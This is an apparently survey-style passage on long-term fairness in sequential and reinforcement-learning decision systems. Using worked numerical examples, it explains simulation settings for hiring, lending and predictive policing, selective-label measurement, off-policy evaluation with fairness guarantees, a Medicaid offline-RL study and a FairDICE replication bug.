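The *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* framework, by Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, includes a hiring simulation in which a company builds a team. Applicants come from a model of the Belgian population. The company sees each applicant and its current team, then hires or rejects the applicant. Each applicant has a "goodness score" between −1 and 1, which estimates how much they would improve the company, and hiring is the correct decision if the score is at least 0.5. The score is a weighted sum, so the company can put more weight on skills or on diversity. The same applicant may therefore be qualified under one set of weights and unqualified under another, so changing the weights can change the true positive rates even if the company makes the same decisions.

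To measure fairness over time, the framework keeps a record of past decisions. Each entry contains the situation, the action, the reward and any feedback on whether the decision was correct. Feedback can be late or missing, as it would be for applicants rejected by a real company. A company that sees one applicant at a time can't compare men and women within a single step, but it can compare them across the record. People can also change groups between entries, for example if an applicant is older when they reapply.

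Individual fairness requires similar people to be treated similarly, so measuring it involves comparing pairs of people. Doing this for the whole record soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 applicants form about 500,000 pairs and 100,000 form about 5 billion. Cimpean and colleagues therefore use only the most recent decisions, so earlier discrimination no longer affects the score.

The second setting, credit card fraud, uses an existing simulator based on real transactions. The card company decides which transactions need an extra identity check, and customers from one continent may face more checks than customers from another. Because of time zones, some continents may appear only at certain hours, so a fair comparison again needs a record that covers different hours. The company's reward rises by 1 for each genuine transaction that succeeds and falls by 1 for each undetected fraud or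 cancelled purchase.

Cimpean and colleagues report that their framework learned fairer policies in several scenarios with only a small loss of reward. They also found that neither group fairness nor individual fairness guaranteed the other. In the hiring setting, past decisions change the team, but the simulator still draws new applicants from the same population model. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a company treats a stream of applicants fairly, but not whether rejections discourage women from applying or training for the job.

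### Finding out which assumptions matter

Researchers usually choose one response rule, or a handful, and report what happens. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, built a tool that simulates many combinations of assumptions and estimates which ones matter most. A developer first lists the choices under their control, such as the lending rule, and the facts about the world they are unsure of, such as how many points a default costs. They give each one several possible values. The tool runs every combination repeatedly, because chance affects each run, until the average result is stable. It then scores each run by the largest increase in unfairness since the start:

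$$\mathrm{MaxInc} = \max_t F_t - F_1$$

where F*ₜ* is the disparity at step *t*. Finally, it fits a regression to estimate how much of the variation in these scores each factor explains.

She and her colleagues tested the tool on three cases. The lending case covered 768 combinations of two lending rules, eight values for the bank's payoffs, four for the points gained by repaying, four for the points lost by defaulting, and three for how strongly scores change. The other cases were a system that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse and one that predicts where crimes will happen.

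| | Lending | Opioid risk | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Simulation runs | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| What they compared | Approval rates of Black and white applicants | Mean risk scores of men and women | Police allocation across districts |
| Average change in unfairness | Up 3.2% | From 0.25% to 2.9% | From 0.7% to 21.5% |
| Most influential factor | Lending rule | Type of prediction model | Share of crimes discovered outside predicted hotspots |
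| Variation it explains | 77% | 97% | 69% |

One or two factors dominated each case. In the opioid case, the choice between two types of prediction model mattered far more than the cutoff at which doctors acted on the score or the assumptions about how patients responded. A developer could therefore slow the growth of the gap by changing the model, without first determining how patients behave. In the policing case, the number of crimes police discovered outside the hotspots mattered most. Discovering more of them made the allocation fairer, which suggests that police should not patrol only the hotspots.

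The lending result is harder to interpret. The profit-maximising rule scored as much fairer in the long term than the equal-opportunity rule, but the score measures how much unfairness grows, not how large it is. Suppose one bank's gap in approval rates grows from 30 to 32 percentage points and another's grows from 5 to 15. The first bank gets the better score, 2 against 10, although its gap is at least twice as large throughout. This may not have happened in the simulations, but the result can't show which rule left the groups more equal.

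The shares in the table also depend on the range of values the developer tries for each assumption. Suppose unfairness equals 2*x* + 10*y*, where *x* varies evenly between 0 and 10 and *y* between 0 and 1. Then *x* accounts for 80 percent of the variation. If *y* also varies between 0 and 10, it accounts for 96 percent, although raising *y* by 1 still adds 10 to unfairness. An assumption that never varies, such as the number of banks, has a share of zero, however important it is in reality.

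Testing every combination of values took just over two hours for the lending case and almost five days for policing. One study tested far fewer combinations, making sure that each pair of values appeared together at least once. For lending, this reduced the number from 768 to 33 and the time to six minutes, and the ranking of the main factors was similar.

They did not check their simulations against real outcomes. A proper check would mean deploying every version of a system on real people, which they call extremely challenging and ethically questionable. Instead, they note that their lending results agree with Liu and colleagues' model. This is weak support, because they took the lending dynamics from Liu and colleagues and from D'Amour and colleagues.

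### People, institutions and events outside the model

Nearly all the lending models described so far have only two groups, and each person stays in one of them. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows everyone's group and that membership doesn't change during training, and they note that earlier work commonly makes the same assumptions. Real people belong to several groups at once. Suppose equal numbers of Belgian men, Belgian women, foreign men and foreign women apply to a company. It hires 20 percent of the Belgian men and foreign women, and 80 percent of the Belgian women and foreign men. Men and women then have the same hiring rate, 50 percent, and so do Belgian and foreign applicants. This company would look perfectly fair in a simulation that compares only men with women, or only Belgians with foreigners.

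Most models let decisions change people's qualifications but not whether they apply. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* is an exception because it simulates discouraged applicants.

The standard settings have only one bank, but a person denied by one bank can usually try another. If one bank lowers its cutoff for group B and its competitors don't, it may attract applicants the others have refused, and its default rate may rise more than a one-bank simulation would predict. Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025) criticise the habit of modelling social systems with a single decision-maker, and have developed three settings in which several interact. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, model several institutions that choose from a shared pool of applicants, where past admissions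 affect who applies later. Lazri and colleagues also point to a lack of realistic settings that use the limited real-world data available. Such settings are harder to build with more decision-makers, because the researcher must assume how each one behaves.

The standard settings also leave out recessions, changes in the law and other outside events. With Liu and colleagues' score changes, a recession that cuts a borrower's chance of repaying from 90 to 60 percent turns an average gain of 52.5 points into an average loss of 15. If people in group B are more likely to lose their jobs in a recession, a policy that narrowed the gap in every simulated year could widen it in the first recession. A policy trained only in a stable economy has had no chance to learn how to respond to one.

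### Changing what happens after a decision

A reinforcement learning algorithm can only choose from the actions its designer includes. In most lending simulations it can only approve or deny a loan, so it can't test whether lowering the late fee would help more than changing the approval cutoff. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) studies the interventions that this restriction excludes.

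In their model, π is a person's probability of repaying on time. People who are denied keep the same probability. For borrowers, it changes to

$$\pi_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \pi_t + k & \text{after paying on time} \\ \pi_t - ck & \text{after paying late} \end{cases}$$

and always stays between 0 and 1. Here *k* is the benefit of paying on time, and *c* measures how severe the penalty for late payment is in comparison. On average, a loan helps a borrower if π is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 2, the borrower needs a probability above 67 percent, but with *c* = 0.5 anything above 33 percent is enough.

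Zhang and Hosoi assume that the bank must use the same cutoff for everyone, because US law prohibits lenders from setting different approval rules by race or sex. They prove that the gap between the groups' average probabilities can't shrink in the next step if, at every level from the cutoff upwards, a larger share of the advantaged group than of the other group is above that level. This holds as long as nobody's probability reaches 0 or 1. The bank could stop the gap from growing by refusing to lend to anyone, but that would hurt the advantaged group without helping the other.

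Suppose 80 percent of A have a 0.9 chance of paying on time and 20 percent have a 0.6 chance, while in B these shares are reversed. Let *k* = 0.05 and *c* = 2. The table shows how much each policy changes the groups' average chance of paying on time, in percentage points.

| Policy | Change in A | Change in B | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend only to people with a 0.9 chance | +2.8 | +0.7 | +2.1 |
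| Lend to everyone | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.7 |
| Lend to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lend to everyone and cut *c* to 0.5 | +3.8 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Lend to everyone and cut *c* to 0 for B only | +2.6 | +3.3 | −0.7 |

Changing the cutoff never narrows the gap in this example. Lowering the penalty for everyone makes both groups better off and slows the growth of the gap, while removing the penalty for B alone narrows it. Zhang and Hosoi call changes of this kind *structural interventions* because they alter the consequences of a decision without changing the decision rule.

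They also found that a policymaker who cares more about efficiency than equality may still do best by helping only the disadvantaged group. The example shows how this can happen. If the bank lends to everyone, removing the penalty adds 3.4 points to B's average but only 1.6 to A's, because more people in B pay late. But someone has to pay for the relief, and Zhang and Hosoi's recommendations depend on how hard such a change is to make. They applied their model to a combination of two US mortgage datasets, so that simulation is also semi-synthetic.

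Rateike and colleagues simulated another structural intervention, advice to rejected applicants. A designer could add late fees or advice to the list of actions, but the simulation would then need a rule for how people respond to each. Those responses may be no better understood than responses to loans.

### What a toy model can establish

The people who built these settings don't present them as forecasts. *Environments*, part of ML-fairness-gym's documentation, calls the library's settings toy examples and warns that good performance in one of them is not enough to certify a system for real use. The FAQ suggests using simulations alongside real data and field tests, to find patterns that researchers can then look for in the real world. She et al. likewise describe their work as "what-if" analysis, and argue that developers who are unsure how people will respond have all the more reason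 to simulate several possibilities.

A simulation meant to isolate one mechanism can reasonably leave out other parts of the real world. Liu and colleagues, for example, needed only one plausible case to refute the idea that equal approval rates always help the disadvantaged group. Leaving out recessions and rival banks made it easier to see how equal approval rates could harm that group, and adding them would not invalidate the counterexample.

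The defence is weaker when researchers use the same settings to show that a training method is fair. Although one simulation is enough to prove that a method sometimes fails, success in one doesn't prove that the method will work for a real bank, whose borrowers may respond differently. Success under many response rules, including some in which loans harm borrowers, gives more reason to expect a method to work elsewhere. Researchers have tested most of the training methods in the previous section under only a few such rules.

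## How can fairness be judged when some outcomes are never observed?

A real bank never learns whether the people it denied would have repaid. This problem, called selective labels, affects every fairness measure that depends on who would have succeeded, including equal opportunity. Demographic parity depends only on decisions and group membership, so the bank can measure it directly.

### Why accepted applicants are not enough

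Suppose 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B would repay a loan, and the bank approves 90 of those in A and 30 of those in B. The true positive rate is 90 percent for A and 30 percent for B. But the bank observes repayment only among applicants it approved, so if it calculates the rates from its own records, it gets 100 percent for both groups.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a test of equal opportunity that counts only accepted people finds no gap between groups under any policy. Training with this measure also did little to reduce the true gap in the paper's lending simulation. The fairness methods A-PPO and ELBERT-PO used it and ended with true gaps of 0.37 and 0.30, compared with 0.38 for plain PPO, which ignores fairness.

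Comparing repayment rates between groups can also mislead. Suppose 80 percent of all applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 40 percent in group B. If a bank picks its borrowers so that 90 percent of them repay in each group, the recorded repayment rates will be equal despite this difference.

### The data loop in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. These records come from residents' reports and from crimes that officers discover. Officers discover crime only where they go, so a district with more patrols gets more records, and the software then sends more patrols there. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this for drug crime in Oakland with PredPol, a commercial system. PredPol kept sending officers back to the same districts, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

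*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The share of red balls represents the software's estimate of A's share of crime.

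Even if crime is equally common in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and on early luck, when it should settle at half. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. An officer who happens to find crime in A during the first few days goes there more often afterwards, and gets too little data from B to correct the mistake.

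If crime is even slightly more common in one district, that district eventually gets all the patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to district A and 11 percent of visits to district B. They want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would mean 48 percent for A and 52 percent for B, but the officer ends up going only to B.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If the districts start with equal records and we ignore luck, A's records must grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B gets 90 percent of the visits. Over a few years, early luck would matter far more than the difference in crime. The loop runs much faster when crime rates differ more and the software forgets old records. In a simulation that used Oakland data and had both features, nearly all patrols went to the busier district within 1,000 days.

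The Oakland records were misleading from the start. The busiest district had 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen one had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates based on public health data put drug incidents in these districts at 3.69 and 2.36 a day, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Patrols allocated in proportion to those estimates would spend 61 percent of their time in the busier district.

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier district 66 percent of the patrols instead of 100 percent. That is close to the correct 61 percent, but the calculation assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rate in both districts.

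Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball is the other colour. If the officer goes to A 90 percent of the time, this discards 90 percent of the discoveries in A and 10 percent of those in B. The chance of adding a ball on a given day is then 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate for A, and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate for B. The two factors are equal, so the mix of balls in the urn approaches the true ratio of the crime rates. The police can filter the records before feeding them in, so the software doesn't have to change.

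With this filter, PredPol's predictions in one-year simulations were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio, whereas without it they varied wildly between runs. But the filter corrects only for how often officers visit. If crime is equally common in both districts and officers record twice as much of it in A, the corrected urn will send two thirds of the patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime doesn't track actual crime.

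### Filling in the missing outcomes

A bank can also predict whether the people it denied would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues use the real outcome *Y* for people the bank approved (D = 1) and a prediction Ŷ for the rest:

$$\tilde{Y} = D\,Y + (1-D)\,\hat{Y}$$

The bank can then calculate any fairness measure from Ỹ, but errors in the predictions will distort it. Let Δ be the true gap between the groups' qualification rates and Δ̃ the gap the bank measures. For each group, let *r* be the share of people the bank rejects and ε the average amount by which it overestimates their chance of repaying. Then

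$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + (r_A\,\epsilon_A - r_B\,\epsilon_B)$$

Suppose 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B would repay, so the true gap is 10 points. The bank's predictions for A are right on average, but it rejects half of B and overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected applicants by 20 points. This raises its estimate for B as a whole by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, to 60 percent. The measured gap is therefore zero, and the bank concludes that the groups are equally qualified.

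The same error affects other measures differently. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. In A, the bank approves 60, of whom 50 repay. Of the 40 it rejects, 10 would have repaid. In B, the bank approves 50, of whom 40 repay. Of the 50 it rejects, 10 would have repaid, but the bank predicts that 20 would have.

| Measure | A | B, true | B, measured | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
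| Would repay | 60% | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 0 |
| True positive rate | 83% | 80% | 67% | 3 points | 17 points |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 70% | 0 | 10 points |

Overestimating repayment in group B hides the difference in qualifications between the groups and makes it look as if the share of correct decisions differs between them. It also makes the bank's true positive rate for B look lower than it is. Underestimating repayment makes the rate look higher. If the bank assumed that everyone it rejected would have defaulted, its measured true positive rate would be 100 percent in both groups, the same as when it counted only the people it accepted.

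Valdrighi and colleagues use the formula to work out when the bank can trust its measurements. The true gap in qualifications or correct decisions stays below a limit ω if the measured gap and the error term are both below ω/2. For a limit of 5 points, both need to be below 2.5 points to give this guarantee. The error term in the example is 10 points, so the measured gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the true gap is below 5. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter because the error also depends on how many people in each group count as would-be repayers.

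The bank can't calculate ε directly because it never sees whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It can estimate ε from people it accepted in the past by giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects. This requires *overlap*, meaning that anyone the bank might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. If the bank has never lent to people with scores below 500, weighting can't show whether they would repay.

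Valdrighi and colleagues also derive an upper limit on ε, which gets tighter with more data and looser as accepted and rejected people become less alike. The bank can therefore make its fairness measurements more reliable by improving its predictions or by rejecting fewer people in a group it knows little about. However, the proof of the final conditions has a gap, because the limit restricts how much the bank can overestimate repayment among rejected people, but the conditions also require a limit on how much the bank can underestimate repayment.

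### Results against an agent that sees everything

The SELLF algorithm trains a lending policy and a predictor together. It penalises the policy when the measured gap exceeds ω/2 and when the applicants it accepts differ greatly from those it rejects. The second penalty encourages the bank to lend to some applicants it would otherwise turn down. The comparison includes an "oracle", a version of A-PPO that is given data on whether each rejected applicant would have repaid.

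Each bank in the lending simulation started with 1,000 units of money. The published reward figures include this sum, so the table below subtracts it.

| Method | Outcomes used for fairness | Gap in true positive rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | None | 0.38 | 625 |
| A-PPO | Accepted people only | 0.37 | 627 |
| A-PPO (oracle) | Everyone | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | Accepted people and predictions | 0.03 | 246 |

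SELLF was as fair as the oracle and earned more, although it earned about 60 percent less than plain PPO. The oracle is therefore not an upper limit on what a method can achieve, since it has better information but uses a different training method. Valdrighi and colleagues attribute SELLF's higher profit than the oracle to its greater tendency to approve risky applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues' other simulations gave less clear results. When the aim was to equalise qualifications among students applying to a preparatory course, SELLF and the oracle both ended with a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for plain PPO. In lending, no method reduced the qualification gap of 0.42. In a simulation of bail decisions, a variant of SELLF closed the gap in true positive rates by releasing nobody. The researchers trained each method only once in each setting and then ran the trained policy ten times,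 so their error margins don't show how much retraining would change the results.

### Estimating an untried policy from old records

SELLF learns by making live decisions, which may be unacceptable if mistakes cause serious harm. *Off-policy evaluation* instead uses records of an old policy's decisions to estimate how a new policy would have done. Its simplest form, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to people who received decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old one.

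Suppose a bank has approved applicants in group B with probability 0.2 each year and wants to know what would happen to their credit scores over two years if it approved them with probability 0.8. Each approval gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each denial gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weight for a two-year history is the product of the two yearly weights. For simplicity, assume everyone with the same history has the same change in score.

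| Decisions | People per 100 in the records | Score change | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, approve | 4 | +60 | 16 | 38.4 |
| Approve, deny | 16 | +30 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Deny, approve | 16 | +20 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Deny, deny | 64 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The average change under the old policy was 10.4 points. The weighted estimate for the new one is 46.4 points, which is exactly right, because the new policy would approve 64 percent of people twice. With *n* people in the records, the general formula is

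$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)G_i$$

where π is the new policy, β is the old one and *G* is the outcome for person *i*.

The estimate is right on average but unreliable, because four people account for 83 percent of it. If chance had put two of those four in the last row instead of the first, the estimate would have been about 27. With six people in the first row, it would have been about 66.

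The problem gets worse quickly as the number of steps grows. Suppose the records cover 9,000 people in A, whom the old policy approved with probability 0.6, and 1,000 people in B, whom it approved with probability 0.2. The new policy approves everyone with probability 0.8. A common measure of the problem is the *effective sample size*, the number of people who would give an equally precise estimate if the bank had tried the new policy on them. For group B, this is roughly 1,000 divided by 3.25 once for each year of decisions, where 3.25 is the average squared weight (0.8²/0.2 + 0.2²/0.8).

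| Years of decisions | Effective sample size, A | Effective sample size, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,714 | 308 |
| 2 | 6,612 | 95 |
| 5 | 4,164 | 3 |

B starts with a ninth as many people as A, but after five years it has less than a thousandth of A's effective sample. The old policy approved B's members less often, so the few approvals get very large weights. Almost all the error in the estimated gap between the groups therefore comes from B. Valdrighi and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance. Without the penalty on differences between accepted and rejected people, their largest weight was over 150 for the group that the bank rarely accepted and about 10 for the other group.

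Importance weighting also fails completely if the old policy never made a decision that the new one would make. A bank with a strict cutoff has no records of loans to applicants below it, so collecting more data under that cutoff won't show what a lower one would do.

### What the records cannot show

Even perfect records of individuals may not show how a population would respond to a new policy. The example above treats each person's history as separate and assumes that a loan has the same effect on a borrower whether the bank approves 20 percent of group B or 80 percent. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, requiring that the effect of a decision on a person not depend on which policy produced the decision.

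This could be wrong in many ways. If the bank approves four times as many people in B, others may hear about it and start applying. New businesses that borrowed from the bank may compete with each other for the same customers. A few approvals under the old policy would show neither effect, because nobody had yet lived in a neighbourhood where most people could get a loan.

If the bank treated the whole population as one state and weighted its history as a single trajectory, it would have only one observation, however many applicants it had served. Because old records can't show how a population would respond, Valdrighi and colleagues tested their method in semi-synthetic settings.

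### Guarantees with high probability

Some methods use old records to approve a policy only when the evidence that it is fair is strong enough. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, RobinHood, in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*. The user chooses one or more definitions of fairness and a maximum probability δ of getting an unfair policy. Metevier and colleagues proved that RobinHood stays within this limit. They tested it on a tutoring system, German credit data and data on reoffending, and found that it performed competitively with other bandit algorithms.

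Weber and colleagues apply the same idea to delayed effects, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after a lending decision. Their algorithm, ELF, uses one part of the records to find a promising policy and the rest to test it, so that it doesn't test the policy on the data used to choose it. ELF estimates the policy's effect by importance weighting and calculates a confidence limit. If the limit doesn't meet the fairness requirement, ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

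Suppose the average savings rate in group B must be at least 10 percent, and δ is 0.1. The estimate for a new policy is 10.4 percent, and the weighted values have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 400 people from B in the test data, the lower confidence limit is about 9.9 percent, so ELF returns nothing. With 1,600 people, the limit is about 10.1 percent, so ELF returns the policy. A small group may therefore wait a long time for a policy that would help it.

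Weber and colleagues tested ELF on data about young people in US foster care. The task was to predict who would find a full-time job, and the fairness requirement was that neither Black nor white youths be worse off on average than under the previous model. ELF never returned an unfair model in 500 trials. Given 4,096 records, it returned a model 91 percent of the time. Methods that enforced one-shot fairness criteria always failed the requirement for Black youths. However, the delayed effects came from an invented formula in which a positive prediction directly made a person better off.

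The requirement in this experiment also does not limit the gap between groups. If white youths gained 50 points on some measure of well-being and Black youths gained 1, the model would pass. ELF can enforce other definitions of fairness, but users get a guarantee only for the definition they choose.

The guarantees depend on several further assumptions. The old policy must have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. The confidence limits must be valid, which for one version of ELF requires averages to be normally distributed. The world must also stay the same between data collection and deployment. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is a particular problem for delayed effects, because measuring an effect over ten years requires data at least ten years old.

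Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If a bank retrains its policy every year with δ = 0.1, the chance of at least one unfair policy in ten years could reach 65 percent, assuming the yearly errors are independent. Using δ = 0.01 would keep that chance below 10 percent but require more data each time. Both methods treat each decision as a single step, so neither guarantee covers a sequence in which this year's loans change next year's applicants.

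*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large datasets with many features, and that its strict guarantee may force a severe trade-off between performance and fairness.

### A study of Medicaid patients

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Care teams decide each week which of its patients to contact, how to reach them and when to follow up. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, trained policies for these decisions on past records from Waymark, the company where they work. The policies chose among nine actions, including phone calls, help with benefits, home visits and doing nothing. The reward was negative after an adverse event, such as an acute medical episode, and zero otherwise.

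The FG-FARL method estimates the risk of harm in each situation and sets a separate risk cutoff for each group. It then learns from the care teams' past actions, using only situations below their group's cutoff, which count as safe. The user can choose between two fairness targets. *Equal coverage* sets the cutoffs so that the same share of each group's situations counts as safe. *Capped harm* makes each group's safe set as large as possible while limiting the rate of adverse events within it.

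With equal coverage across racial groups, between 87.5 and 88.1 percent of each group's situations counted as safe, and adverse events followed 1.1 to 1.2 percent of those. With capped harm, about 99.6 percent counted as safe, and adverse events followed 1.6 to 1.8 percent. The method came close to its targets. But equal coverage doesn't mean that patients in each group are equally likely to get a call or a visit, because coverage here describes which records the policy learns from, and doing nothing is one of the actions it can learn.

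Basu and colleagues estimated the policies' value with a *doubly robust* method, which combines importance weights with a model of future rewards. Values closer to zero mean less harm. FG-FARL scored −0.157 (95 percent confidence interval −0.171 to −0.144), and a simpler method that reweighted the groups and imitated past decisions scored almost the same. The estimates for FG-FARL by racial group follow.

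| Group | Patient histories | Estimated value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |

Basu and colleagues write that the estimates overlap across groups, which is true of most pairs. But the interval for "Other" lies entirely below those for Black and white patients, which suggests a difference in outcomes. The reported p-values, all above 0.9, are for comparisons of the two methods within each group, not for differences between groups. The intervals for Asian and Hispanic patients are about three times as wide as the one for white patients, so the study could easily miss a serious disparity affecting either group.

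The results also depend on the choice of estimator. As a check, Basu and colleagues used a different estimator to evaluate policies from another learning algorithm, and the values ranged from −4.3 to +4.2. Six of the nine were positive, which must be wrong because no reward is above zero. The main estimates are more plausible, but they require a model of how care teams chose their actions. If a nurse visited patients who sounded unwell on the phone and the records didn't mention it, home visits would appear to cause harm. The study shows that the fairness targets can be met on past records, but it doesn't show that they make care fairer, because no patient received care under the new policy.

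### When a bank knows less about one group

Wide intervals for small groups can also affect decisions about individuals. Lee and colleagues distinguish six sources of uncertainty. The first is which inequalities the decision-maker should correct. The next three are whether the data represent the population, whether the features measure what they should, and whether the model is the right one. The last two, which concern individuals, are how precise a prediction is and what would have happened under the opposite decision.

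Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least an 80 percent estimated chance of repaying. It estimates a 76 percent chance for two applicants, one from group A and one from group B. The margin of error is 3 points for the applicant from A, as it would be with about 780 comparable past borrowers, and 10 points for the applicant from B, as it would be with about 70. An ordinary rule uses only the estimate and denies both. One of the rules that Lee and colleagues describe adds the margin of error to the estimate, so it denies the applicant from A at 79 percent and approves the applicant from B at 86 percent.

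Lee and colleagues argue that this differs from affirmative action because the rule responds to uncertainty, not group membership. An applicant from A with an unusual file would get the same benefit. The advantage also shrinks as the bank lends to more people like the applicant from B and its margin of error for them narrows. But the applicant from A could reasonably object that they are losing out because the bank already knows a lot about people like them.

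Researchers tested several lending strategies on simulated loan applications over ten quarters. Three lent to some uncertain applicants. One chose them at random, one favoured those more likely to repay, and one chose at random among those whose margin of error included the approval cutoff. These three made little difference. Another strategy had no explicit fairness constraint but took account of what denied applicants would have done. It was much fairer when the data had moderate historical and measurement bias, and it cost the bank no profit.

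The reason for this result is unclear. Lee and colleagues define the bank's utility so that denying a good borrower counts as a loss, but their training formula credits the bank with the expected profit from the denied loan. Under that formula, approving and denying have the same expected value whenever the predictions are accurate. Either the printed formula contains a mistake, or the method worked for some other reason.

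### Who pays for trial loans?

Most of the problems above would shrink if banks sometimes lent to people they would normally reject. Such trial loans provide the overlap that weighting needs and let the bank check its predictions about people it would normally reject. Kilbertus and colleagues (2020) showed that a lender that never explores can get stuck with a policy that is worse for both profit and fairness. They proposed approving everyone who looks clearly profitable and choosing at random among the rest.

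Trial loans give the bank information, but their effects on the bank and the borrower depend on the borrower's chance of repaying. With the payoffs and score changes from the earlier worked example, a trial loan to someone with a 70 percent chance of repaying costs the bank 0.5 on average but slightly raises the borrower's expected credit score. If the chance is 60 percent, the loan costs the bank 1 on average and lowers the borrower's expected score.

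Average outcomes also obscure the harm to borrowers who default. To estimate a repayment rate of about 70 percent to within 5 percentage points, the bank needs about 320 trial loans. About 96 of those borrowers will default and lose 150 credit-score points each, and the bank will lose about 160 units overall. If the bank learns that it has been too strict, later applicants benefit most. If it makes more trial loans to the groups it knows least about, people from historically excluded groups will receive more of the loans and also have more of the defaults.

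A bank could protect trial borrowers by making the loans small or by not reporting defaults to credit agencies. But people may repay differently when a default has no consequences, so the results might not apply to ordinary loans. The bank could also limit trials to people who are likely to benefit, but it runs the trials because it is unsure who they are.

In other settings, exploration burdens different people. A court that explores by releasing a defendant it would normally jail benefits the defendant but puts possible victims at risk. Police who explore by increasing patrols in a quiet district impose stops and searches on its residents. Lee and colleagues warn that exploration may be unjustifiable or even illegal in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. They also cite research showing that people judge random procedures partly by how familiar the procedures are,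 so an applicant might accept a public lottery but resent a random number hidden in an algorithm. The rule proposed by Jabbari and colleagues would let a system choose randomly while it is learning, but would not let it deliberately favour an option that it has good evidence is worse.

Refusing to explore also harms people who would have repaid a loan but never get one. They are harder to notice than borrowers who default, because the bank has no record of whether they would have repaid.

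A bank can sometimes learn about rejected applicants without running trials. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) proposed using differences in leniency among human decision-makers. If one loan officer approves 90 percent of applicants and another approves 50 percent, the first officer's records show how many of the people the second would reject go on to repay. This works only if both officers see similar applicants, and it provides no repayment data on the 10 percent whom the lenient officer rejects.

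## What should an evaluation of a fair policy test and report?

A claim that a policy is fair over time can be wrong even with complete data on everyone's outcomes. For instance, the code may not implement the method, or the policy may be fair only for the number of steps the researchers simulated. Different tests expose these mistakes, and a method can pass one and fail another.

### Does the code carry out the method?

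FairDICE (Kim et al., NeurIPS 2025) is a method for maximising welfare from recorded data. It gives each objective, such as one group's return, more weight when the return is lower. Under Nash welfare, the ideal weight is 1 divided by the return, so returns of 10 and 2 get weights of 0.1 and 0.5.

From these weights, FairDICE works out how strongly to imitate each recorded action. If *w*ᵢ is the importance of action *a*ᵢ in state *s*ᵢ, training maximises

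$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If every *w*ᵢ is 1, this is *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the data. A setting, β, controls how close each *w*ᵢ stays to 1.

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to replicate the results. They found an error in the code for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. The code multiplied every weight by every action's log-probability, instead of only by its own, and added up all the products:

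$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)$$

Suppose three recorded actions have importance weights of 2, 0.7 and 0.3. FairDICE should imitate the first almost seven times as strongly as the third, but the faulty code multiplied all three log-probabilities by the same total, 3. It also rescaled the weights to average 1, so the total stayed practically constant. In continuous tasks, FairDICE therefore imitated all its recorded actions equally, and its fairness calculations had no effect on the policy. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the error was in both the published code and the unpublished code for these tasks. They had not released a corrected version by early May 2026.

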